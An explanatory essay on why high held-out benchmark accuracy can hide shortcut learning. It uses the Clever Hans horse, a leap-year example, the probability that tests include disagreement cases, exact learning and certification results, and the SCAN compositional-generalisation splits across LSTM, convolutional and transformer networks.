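# Why high benchmark accuracy can hide whether a learner has acquired the intended rule

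## What a held-out test measures and what it means to learn a rule

In machine learning, developers produce programs from examples instead of writing the instructions by hand. They usually judge such a program by its accuracy on a *held-out test*, a set of examples kept back during training. A benchmark is a held-out test that many groups share so that they can compare their programs. A high score means that the program correctly answers questions much like the ones it trained on. It doesn't show how the program reaches those answers, and two programs with the same score can behave quite differently when the questions change. Psychologists encountered this problem with a horse half a century before machine learning had a name.

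### Clever Hans

In 1904, visitors to a courtyard in the north of Berlin could watch a horse named Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a forefoot. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had worked with it for about four years, rewarded it with bread and carrots, and charged no fee. Hans tapped nine and then ten for 2/5 plus 1/2, and 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28 for the factors of 28. It also gave dates, told the time and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators put it at the level of a child of 13 or 14. The fullest account is *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), by the psychologist who worked out how the horse produced its answers.

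Fraud looked unlikely. Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, a circus manager among them, found no tricks. Some sceptics put the whole thing down to memory, but visitors made up their own questions, so Hans could hardly have learned all the answers by heart. (In modern terms, the horse was passing a held-out test every day.)

Oskar Pfungst tested Hans, the horse, both with and without someone present who knew the answer. When Hans was shown number cards that only he could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner could also see the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst repeated each sum immediately with the answer known,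 and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Von Osten had an explanation for failures like these: the horse noticed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect. Pfungst's next test is hard to square with that. He fitted Hans with large blinders and asked for numbers that he knew perfectly well. While Hans could see him, it was right in 89% of 56 trials, and while it could not, in 6% of 35. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference either. (An earlier pair had been too small. Hans kept trying to peer round the edge, and in the trials where nobody could tell whether it had succeeded, it was right 72% of the time. Some observers had concluded from tests of this sort that Hans needed no visual signs.)

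The sign turned out to be a head movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they had in mind, their heads jerked up very slightly and involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

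Von Osten thought he had been rewarding arithmetic, but the horse could earn the same carrots by tapping until the questioner's head came up, as long as the questioner knew the answer. At the exhibitions, the questioner nearly always did. Asking more or harder sums in the usual way could not have shown whether the horse was doing arithmetic or watching for the head to move.

### The terms, on a small example

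To define the terms, suppose some engineers want a program that tells whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, the one in everyday use, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

A *learner* is a learning algorithm together with its architecture and training procedure. It might be, for example, a small neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) and the method for adjusting those weights after each mistake. One learner can produce many trained models because each training run usually starts from different random weights.

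A *rule* is a mapping from every possible input to an answer. "Yes if 4 divides the year" is a rule, and so is "yes to everything". Two programs that always give the same answers follow the same rule, even if they calculate those answers differently. The *intended rule* is the one the task's designers want learned, in this case the full Gregorian leap-year rule.

The engineers draw their examples from the years 1901 to 2099, with each year equally likely. This process, including how often it produces each kind of example, is the *training distribution*. They train on 150 of the 199 years and keep the other 49 as the held-out test. Any year from 1901 to 2099 is *in-distribution*. The year 1900 is *out-of-distribution* because the process could not have produced it.

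Now suppose the network learns "yes if 4 divides the year". The only century year in the range is 2000, which is a leap year, so this simpler rule is right on all 199 years and gets a perfect score on the held-out test. But it is wrong about 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on most or all inputs like the training data but fails on others. The *disagreement region* of two rules is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. Here, no year in the training distribution falls in that region.

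To find out which rule the network learned, the engineers need a *targeted probe*, a test on which the intended rule and a named rival give different results. The years 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 would work, because none is a leap year under the Gregorian rule but all are under the shortcut. Testing out-of-distribution is not enough by itself. Nearly all years picked at random from the next ten thousand would be new to the network, but fewer than one in a hundred would separate the two rules. Pfungst's use of a questioner who didn't know the answer was a targeted probe, and his use of small blinders was a bad one.

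### Why held-out tests became standard

A program could also fail at leap years in a cruder way, by storing the 150 training years with their answers and guessing at everything else. It would answer every training example correctly. Held-out tests catch this kind of memorisation, which is the main reason researchers adopted them.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice of testing on held-out data back to a set of handwritten characters that Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected from 50 writers in 1959. Woody Bledsoe, another early researcher in character recognition, trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may have been the first split of this kind. The method got about 60% of the characters wrong. A 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart described "testing on the training data" as a common mistake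 in early work. Held-out testing became a norm in the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded a good deal of artificial intelligence research that did not deliver what was promised, and it wanted to know whether its projects were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA defined concrete problems, published the training data and scored everyone on data their programs had not seen.

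The fraction of wrong answers on a held-out test estimates the model's *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Here f is the trained model, X is an input drawn at random from the distribution, Y is its correct answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error on n test examples is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 questions, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence.

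This is a good guarantee, and it holds whatever rule the model follows. But the expected error weights each input by how often it occurs, so mistakes on inputs that never occur don't affect it. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore hold that a score supports claims about the particular learning problem, but that claims about the underlying task, such as recognising images, need further assumptions about how well the data represent that task. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states more bluntly that generalisation in this sense means doing well on more data from the same source, not on data from other sources.

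Splitting the data at random doesn't reveal shortcuts, because accidental patterns in the data end up in both the training and test sets. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as the reason a model that relies on such a pattern keeps its high accuracy through selection and evaluation. Researchers call this reliance the Clever Hans effect.

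### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The network has to classify each image as containing a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons, which are smaller, are always in the top left or bottom right.

At least three rules therefore solve the problem. One goes by shape, another counts white pixels, and another goes by location. All three are right on the training images and on any held-out test with the same layout, so no score on such a test can distinguish them. (The location rule isn't even especially simple. Neither "top" nor "right" tells you anything alone; it takes the combination.)

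Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, on these images. It did very well on new images with the usual layout. When they tested it on images in which location no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where stars usually appear. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

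Testing a learner on shapes that have been moved reveals whether it relies on the location rule, but not whether it counts pixels.

| Rule | Training images | Held-out test, same layout | Location made uninformative | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | solves | solves | solves | solves |
| White-pixel count | solves | solves | solves | fails |
| Location | solves | solves | fails | solves |

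Even if the network had passed the location test, that would not have been enough to conclude that it recognised shapes, because a probe is built to rule out only the alternative explanations its designers thought of.

Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into nested groups by the tests they pass. The widest group holds every possible rule, and most of these don't fit the training data. One example is "star whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because every image has white pixels. Within it is the group of rules that fit the training data. Some of these fail on a held-out test from the same distribution, as the stored list of leap years does, and this failure is called overfitting. The rules that also pass the held-out test form a smaller group, and they score high on benchmarks. This group includes both shortcuts and the intended rule, and out-of-distribution tests separate them.

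The innermost boundary, which separates the intended rule from shortcuts, is less firm than the others. We can check whether a rule fits the training set and, up to sampling error, whether it passes a held-out test. But we can never run every possible out-of-distribution test, and a shortcut that nobody has thought to test for will look just like the intended rule.

### Who decides which rule is intended

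Nothing in the star and moon images indicates that shape is the intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot tell it from a shortcut using the training data alone. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) make the more general point that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

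One proposed definition of a shortcut is a feature whose connection with the right answer is not causal. This definition would not depend on what anyone wants the learner to do. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) mentions it among several proposals and notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers generally use the word "shortcut" informally.

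An example from Bell and Wang shows a problem with the causal proposal. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, but brightness does not cause tides. Yet someone who only wants to predict the tides could do reasonably well by measuring brightness, and would have no reason to call that a failure. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, didn't hold up on new data, wasn't what a person would use, or caused harm. A correlation can be open to one of these objections and not another. For example, a program that reads medical scans using a cue no doctor uses fails the human-likeness standard, but it may still be what the hospital wants if it outperforms doctors.

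In the leap-year example, the training data don't determine which rule is the intended one. In the older Julian calendar, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Engineers who wanted a Julian program could train a network on the same 150 years with the same answers. Their intended rule would be "yes if 4 divides the year", and a network that learned the Gregorian exception for century years would have learned the wrong rule.

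## Why ordinary test questions rarely separate two similar rules

In the leap-year example, the shortcut and the intended rule never disagreed on the training distribution, so no held-out test from it could distinguish them. More often, two rules disagree on a few inputs. Suppose the engineers had drawn their years from a full 400-year cycle of the Gregorian calendar. Each cycle has three century years that are not leap years, so "yes if 4 divides the year" would be wrong on 3 inputs in 400, or 0.75%. A held-out test of 49 random years has about a 31% chance of including at least one of them, so the shortcut would still get a perfect score about 69% of the time.

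### The arithmetic of disagreement

Call the two rules h and h′, and let δ be the probability that a random test input falls in their disagreement region:

δ = P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)).

Wherever the rules agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs add the same amount to each rule's accuracy. Any difference in accuracy has to come from the disagreement region, which holds only a fraction δ of the test inputs. Therefore

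|accuracy(h) − accuracy(h′)| ≤ δ.

The gap is exactly δ when one of the two rules is the intended rule, since that rule is right throughout the region. The gap between two shortcuts can be smaller, or even zero if each is right on half the region.

If a random question has probability δ of falling where the two rules disagree, then n independent questions all miss that region with probability (1 − δ)^n. The test therefore includes at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is roughly nδ when nδ is small. For a 95% chance of including one, the test needs about 3/δ questions, or 398 in the leap-year example.

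Even when a test includes questions that separate the two rules, the difference in score may be too small to notice. A benchmark result is usually a single percentage with some sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). This is 0.7 percentage points for an accuracy of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, and about 3 points for an accuracy around 84% on a programming benchmark with 164 questions. The leap-year shortcut lowers accuracy by 0.75 points, which is about one standard error on the larger benchmark and too small to detect on the smaller one. The standard error shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, but even at 99% on 10,000 questions it is 0.1 points, so a δ of one in ten thousand would still be undetectable.

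Miller recommends comparing two models question by question on the same test, which removes the noise from questions that both get right or both get wrong. If one model is always right and the other fails only in the disagreement region, the standard error of the difference drops to √(δ(1 − δ)/n). The accuracy gap is then about √(nδ) standard errors, where nδ is the expected number of disagreement questions in the test. Pairing therefore helps a good deal if the test has a dozen such questions, but it doesn't help if the test has none.

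The top scores on many current benchmarks are already too close to separate statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, which roughly means that this was true of the five best models. The exact share depends on how the error bars are calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which widens the error bars. With the real n, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than a fifth kept the same grade on the study's five-grade saturation scale.

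### "At least" and "greater than"

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which δ is far smaller. The input is a string of bits (binary digits) that the learner should read as two numbers side by side. The intended rule is to answer "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the rival rule is to answer "yes" only if the left number is greater. The two rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal.

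If the numbers have 20 bits each, a random right number equals the left one with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. The rival's expected accuracy is therefore above 99.9999%. About 99% of tests with 10,000 random questions contain no ties, and the rival scores 100% on those tests.

| Random questions | Chance of a disagreement, leap years (δ = 0.0075) | Chance of a disagreement, 20-bit numbers (δ = 2^−20) |
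|---|---|---|
| 49 | 31% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 61% |

A test needs about 3.1 million random questions to have a 95% chance of including a tie. One deliberately chosen tie, such as whether 7 is at least 7, is enough to separate the two rules.

Both rules are ordinary. Each gives "yes" on about half of all inputs, and uniform random questions cover the inputs as evenly as possible. Both are also *linear classifiers*, which multiply each bit by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. They use the same weights and differ only in the threshold. The rules disagree on many inputs, since there are 1,048,576 ties, but these are scattered among about 1.1 trillion inputs.

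The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, learned to add binary numbers. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) recount in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that it succeeded on random numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training, but later tests exposed failures on sums with long carries. Random sums seldom have long carries, because a carry can travel through 20 given positions only if the two numbers have different bits at every one of them, and the chance of that is 2^−20.

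### Expected loss and worst-case loss

A held-out test estimates the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], and *statistical learning* is the attempt to make this small. György and colleagues contrast it with *exact learning*, a term from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, in which the learner must end up with a rule that is right on every possible input. The quantity to make small is then the worst-case loss,

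R\*(f) = sup_x E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x].

R\* is the model's average loss on the input x where it does worst (an average because an input may have more than one acceptable answer). If every input has a single right answer, R\* is 0 for a model that is right everywhere and 1 for a model that makes at least one mistake. The "greater than" rule has an R of about one in a million and an R\* of 1.

R\* is also the model's largest expected error under any distribution of inputs, with the right answers held fixed. This is because expected error is highest when all the probability is on the model's worst input. Learning exactly therefore means passing every possible out-of-distribution test, and doing well on a fixed set of benchmarks doesn't guarantee doing well on the next one.

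Learning a rule exactly can also take far more data than learning it to a low average error. For linear classifiers on d bits, on the order of d² random examples (ignoring logarithmic factors) bring the expected error below 1/d, whatever distribution the examples come from. Learning the classifier exactly can take on the order of 2^d examples.

### What random examples leave undecided

The same counting applies to training, where a lack of ties does more damage than it does in a test. The test fails to detect the wrong rule, while a learner trained without ties has no evidence about which rule is right.

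György and colleagues make this precise in Theorem 3.2. Let H be a set of candidate rules, and let δ now be the smallest probability that two different rules in H disagree, δ = inf P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) over all pairs h ≠ h′ in H. If the number of training examples n is less than 1/(2δ), then for every learner there is some rule in H that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

The proof is short:

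1. Take two rules that disagree with probability δ. With probability (1 − δ)^n, all n training examples miss their disagreement region.
2. When that happens, the training data are identical whichever of the two rules supplied the answers, so the learner returns the same model in both cases.
3. That model can't match both rules. The learner's two failure probabilities, one for each rule, must therefore add up to at least (1 − δ)^n, and the larger of them is at least half of that.
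4. Since (1 − δ)^n ≥ 1 − nδ, and nδ is below 1/2, the larger failure probability is at least 1/4.

The rules "at least" and "greater than" a given threshold disagree on only one 20-bit number, the threshold itself. The share of inputs that separates them, δ, is therefore 1/2^20, and 1/(2δ) is 524,288. With fewer random examples than that, every learner will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time.

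Their Proposition 3.1 gives an extreme case. The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely. One rule gives "no" for every string, and the other gives "yes" only for the string of all zeros. If n grows more slowly than 2^d, every learner fails on one of these two rules with a probability that does not shrink as d grows.

The training distribution here has *full support*, meaning that every possible input has some probability of being drawn. Gaps in the distribution, which people often blame when a model fails on new inputs, therefore can't explain a failure here. But for strings of 100 bits, the probability of drawing any particular one is 2^−100. A computer that had drawn a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in 3,000 of having drawn all zeros. The learner needs an example from the disagreement region in its actual data, and full support doesn't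 guarantee one in any sample of practical size.

Theorem 3.2 guarantees that a learner will fail on one of the two rules, but doesn't specify which. A learner that favors "at least" from the start could therefore get the comparison task right without ever seeing a tie. For example, a program that always returns "at least", regardless of its training data, would do the task perfectly. A learner's tendency to choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well is called an *inductive bias*.

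Many common networks can't have that bias because they are too symmetric. One example is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that starts from random weights. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout its training data swaps its answers too, and before training it has no way to treat the symbol 0 differently from the symbol 1. Exchanging 0 and 1 in every input makes the larger number the smaller, so "left ≥ right" becomes "right ≥ left". Swapping the answers as well turns this into "left > right". Because the learner treats both swaps symmetrically, it must fail equally often on the two rules, and therefore at least a quarter of the time on the intended one. György and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 3.3. The argument doesn't apply to a language model that has already learned from text what the digits mean.

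Far fewer examples are needed if they are chosen deliberately. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier on d bits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a maximum-margin classifier recovers the rule exactly. This learner places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. For two 20-bit numbers, the set contains at most 82 examples, compared with half a million random ones. But choosing the set requires already knowing the rule, and the set is specific to the learner. György and colleagues expect a neural network trained on the same 82 examples to do very poorly.

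### Do reasoning systems need exact learning?

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that to get reliable deductive reasoning from systems that learn, researchers must stop optimising average performance over distributions of problems and aim for correctness on every well-formed input. A tax code or an insurance policy fixes the right answer to any well-specified question about it, and the developer of a general-purpose system can't know which questions people will ask. When developers find a benchmark on which a model does badly, they habitually add data and retrain. György and colleagues take this as a sign that developers want correctness everywhere but are pursuing it the wrong way. Part of their evidence is that networks that solve logic puzzles almost perfectly can fall to chance when a different process generates the puzzles.

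Average accuracy may be all that matters if a model is used on questions like those in the test. A program that gets one comparison in a million wrong is more reliable than most of what surrounds it. György and colleagues accept that ever larger models, trained against ever more benchmarks, might eventually become exact, or at least stop making embarrassing mistakes for most practical purposes. But they argue that as people give models more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. That seems right for some uses but not for others, such as compiling a grocery list, which is one of their own examples of everyday deduction.

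I would put more weight on the condition itself, since use often does not resemble the test.

Ties are rare among random 20-bit numbers, but they are common in everyday data such as exam marks, where many students score exactly the pass mark of 50.

Scale also matters, even when use resembles the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model in service often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested. Over a hundred million random comparisons, a model that follows the "greater than" rule would encounter about 95 ties. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes measuring the small probability of a bad output on each test query and extrapolating to the number of queries in service. This wouldn't help here, because the model has zero probability of error on any question except a tie, so a test without ties gives no error rate to extrapolate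 from.

Small errors also compound when a program repeats a learned step, as Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a thousand steps are all right only 37% of the time. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that a network can learn certain graph algorithms exactly, with high probability, by training on single instructions instead of whole problems. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and limits on memory and on the number of connections per node.

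Another objection is that many tasks have no exact rule to learn. György and colleagues accept this for image and speech recognition, where only the data define the solution, and they restrict their claim to reasoning. They admit that even reasoning problems are rarely fully specific when stated in ordinary language, though they don't consider this a fundamental problem. Their definition allows an input to have several acceptable answers, but it doesn't determine which answers are acceptable when people disagree. Until someone resolves that disagreement, no one can calculate the worst-case loss.

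A learned system could translate questions into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a conventional program. One objection is that the translation must itself be flawless. Goedel-Prover, a 2025 system by Yong Lin and colleagues, correctly translated 76% of statements on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material.

### Checking that a model is exact

György and colleagues acknowledge that exactness is hard to verify. Checking a network by brute force might require testing all 1.1 trillion possible inputs, even when each input is just two 20-bit numbers. They suggest formal verification and deliberate searches for failures, and add that a goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can confirm that it has been met.

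A tie rules out "greater than", but it doesn't rule out every other wrong rule. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) define a *certificate* as a set of questions, with answers, that eliminates every rule in a given class except the intended one, and they ask how small it can be. Their strongest result concerns threshold circuits, which are networks of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. If a circuit at least two layers deep follows the intended rule on n bits, and the class allows circuits with one more unit, then the smallest certificate contains all 2^n inputs. The extra unit can detect one particular input and force a wrong answer there. Such a circuit exists for every input, and each question eliminates only one of them.

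Nobody trains circuits like that on purpose, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked at models from ordinary training. They tested 450 transformers trained to recognise correct sums, 150 each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Every model had already made no errors on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers from the training data and as many from a validation set. Each pair came with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit wrong. The held-out test used other pairs, from 16,384 at 8 bits to about 4.2 million at 12 bits. On that test, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made mistakes.

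No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same held-out question, so exposing them all takes at least ten questions. Choosing those ten requires already knowing where the errors are. A random sample would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 questions for a 95% chance of catching every faulty model, mainly because one model made only one error. Testing only the correct sums and those with a wrong bit in the three highest positions cuts the pool to a third and keeps 90% of the error locations. Most of the trained models made no held-out errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in practice than in their worst case.

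Papazov and colleagues offer the most encouraging response so far, which is to change what the learner sees. They trained small networks on step-by-step records of someone doing arithmetic on a grid, including every symbol read, symbol written and move. After training on 25 records of binary additions with at most three digits, several networks added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. The team then extracted a simple finite machine from trained networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that the machine is correct for numbers of any length, and the team checked them. Extending this guarantee to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which the team supports with experiments.

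Papazov and colleagues needed a proof because longer tests would not have been enough. They show that no general procedure can take two such machines and determine how long the test inputs must get before agreement on all of them guarantees agreement on every input. They also built a faulty adding machine that matches every possible training record of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. It has 14 internal states, while the correct machine has 11. Their larger networks were big enough to represent the faulty machine, and the training data could not have ruled it out, yet five of the six larger configurations for addition still passed at 5,000 digits. They attribute this to a helpful inductive bias in the training method, but have not identified the source of that bias.

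## Command-following networks that pass one held-out test and fail another

Random questions may never separate two rules that rarely disagree. Experimenters can instead invent a language small enough to list in full, keep one kind of sentence out of the training data, and test on that kind alone. Lake and Baroni (2018) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with a language called SCAN. The same learner scored 99.7% on one held-out test and 0.08% on another.

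### The SCAN commands

SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct translation into actions. "Jump twice and walk", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP WALK. The commands use 13 words, and the translations use six actions: JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN and RTURN.

| Command | Correct translation |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
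| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk after jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP WALK |

The intended rule is to work out what each part of a command means and then combine those meanings. "Twice" means doing an action two times, whatever the action is, so a person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" already understands "jump twice". This property of language is called *compositionality*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others had long argued that neural networks can't capture it.

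Lake and Baroni used pairs of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One network reads the command and condenses it into a list of numbers, and the other turns that list into actions. They tried 180 versions, with five training runs each, and analysed the best overall performer in most detail. This was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory, with two layers of 200 units. For every test, they trained it from scratch on 100,000 presentations of commands, changing only which commands were used for training and testing. After training, it translated more than 99.5% of its training commands correctly.

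### Five ways to split them

A random split puts 80% of the commands in the training set and 20% in the test set. Every test command is a new combination of parts that appear in training. For instance, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was a test command, and both of its halves occurred 83 times in training. This split tests whether the network can recombine familiar pieces, and the LSTM scored 99.7%. When trained on only 4% of the commands, it still got about 93% of the rest right.

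Another split divides the commands by how many actions they need. The training set holds the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set holds the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. This tests whether the network can build longer sequences than it has ever produced. The network scored 13.8%, and nearly all its successes were on the test commands most like the training ones. The test also requires the network to end its output at the right point, which is a separate skill from combining meanings. But when Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the score rose only to 23.6%.

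The remaining two splits in their paper test whether the network can combine a command with others after training on it only in isolation. In the first, the training set contains "turn left" by itself and every kind of command that doesn't include it, and the test set contains the longer commands that do. The LSTM scored 90.0% on this split and 0.08% on the second, which uses "jump" instead of "turn left".

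The gap arose because the network had often produced the action for "turn left" inside longer sequences, even though the phrase itself was new in combination. "Walk left", for example, translates as LTURN WALK. The network had only ever produced JUMP alone. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by making "jump" mean WALK throughout the data. A transformer then translated the longer "jump" commands almost perfectly, although the word "jump" still occurred only by itself in training.

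In a typical run of the original "jump" experiment, the LSTM got just two of the longer commands right. One was "jump and run opposite right", whose translation, JUMP RTURN RTURN RUN, begins with the single action it had practised. It failed on "jump twice". The LSTM did well in the "turn left" experiment, but all 45 errors in a typical run were on commands joined by "and" or "after" in which one part was just "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, it could translate "jump right and turn left twice", but not "jump right and turn left".

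Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, added the "around right" split, using the same LSTM and settings. They removed from training every command in which a verb comes before "around right". The training data still included many examples of "around left", "right" and "opposite right", so only the combination of "around" with "right" was new in the test. The network scored 2.46%. When they instead removed only "jump around right" and kept commands such as "walk around right", it scored 98.43%.

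Loula and colleagues then measured how many examples it took to get from one result to the other. Training on "around right" with a single verb was enough for nearly perfect scores on "jump around right", but only if that verb appeared in many different commands. The network scored about 70% with 64 such commands, and its score peaked at 512 commands. A learner that had worked out "around" and "right" separately should have needed none of these examples. They conclude that the network was accumulating evidence about a specific pattern.

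The same architecture, trained the same way, passes or fails depending on which commands the experimenters withhold. Each split needs its own training set, so each score belongs to a different trained model. The model trained on the random split gets nearly all of SCAN right, so it would be wrong to say that it failed to learn SCAN. The harder splits show the learner's inductive bias, because the training data in the "jump" split fit the intended rule and many others equally well.

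That bias matters whenever new words appear. Lake and Baroni trained a similar network to translate short English sentences into French, and included "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times in the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is very daxy". It correctly translated all eight variations with "tired", an adjective that had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

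### Different architectures fail in different places

In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) ran the same tests on a convolutional network, which processes small windows of neighbouring words. The network reached 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". Guessing would score practically zero, so the network had clearly learned something that generalised.

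The network's errors were spread fairly evenly across the words in the commands. It often got one command right and failed on another that differed only in a verb that behaves identically. It translated "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run", and it managed "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". The researchers had first suspected that it had learned some of the rules and missed others, such as "twice" but not "thrice", but its errors should then have clustered around particular words. No short list of rules, right or wrong, would produce the errors it made, so its score of 69% doesn't mean that it had learned 69% of the rules.

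A plain transformer shows almost the opposite pattern. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) found that it scored 3.4% on the "jump" test and 97.6% on the "around right" test.

| Withheld from training | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequences of more than 22 actions | 13.8% | near 0% | about 10% |
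| "Turn left" in combination | 90.0% | near 100% | not reported |
| "Jump" in combination | 0.08% | 69.2% | 3.4% |
| "Around right" after a verb | 2.46% | 56.7% | 97.6% |

(The LSTM column shows one fixed set of settings. The "jump" and "around right" scores of the other two networks come from the best settings for each split, but this explains little of the gap, since the best LSTM managed only 1.2% on "jump".)

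All three networks score about the same on the random split. The convolutional network scores far higher than the transformer on "jump" but far lower on "around right", so which architecture generalises better depends on the test, even within SCAN.

### Five meanings of "compositional"

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers disagree about whether neural networks are compositional partly because they mean different things by the word. The paper identifies five meanings and presents a test for each. In its artificial task, networks follow instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "remove_first" drops the first of two strings, so "echo remove_first D K , E F" gives E F F.

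*Systematicity* is the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of functions, such as "swap repeat", and never put the two functions in a pair side by side in training. Every test instruction contained at least one of these pairs.

*Productivity* concerns length. The networks trained on instructions with up to eight functions and then had to carry out instructions with nine or more.

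*Substitutivity* means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged. Four functions each had an invented synonym. In the easier version, the synonym replaced the original word half the time. In the harder version, the synonym appeared in only 0.1% of the training examples, always as the only function in the instruction.

*Localism* means working out the smallest parts of an instruction before the larger ones. To test for it, Hupkes and colleagues had a network solve the innermost function, put its answer back into the instruction, and continue outwards. They then compared the final answer with the same network's answer when given the whole instruction at once.

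Children *overgeneralise* when they say "goed" instead of "went". The mistake suggests that a learner has picked up a rule, because memory alone would not produce it. Hupkes and colleagues gave four function pairs irregular meanings in a small number of training examples. They measured the share of these exceptions for which a network gave the regular answer, and recorded the highest share reached during training.

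| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, frequent synonyms | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, rare synonyms | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation (peak) | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism figures measure how often two answers match, whether or not they are correct. The other tests count correct answers, except that the overgeneralisation test treats the regular answer as correct.

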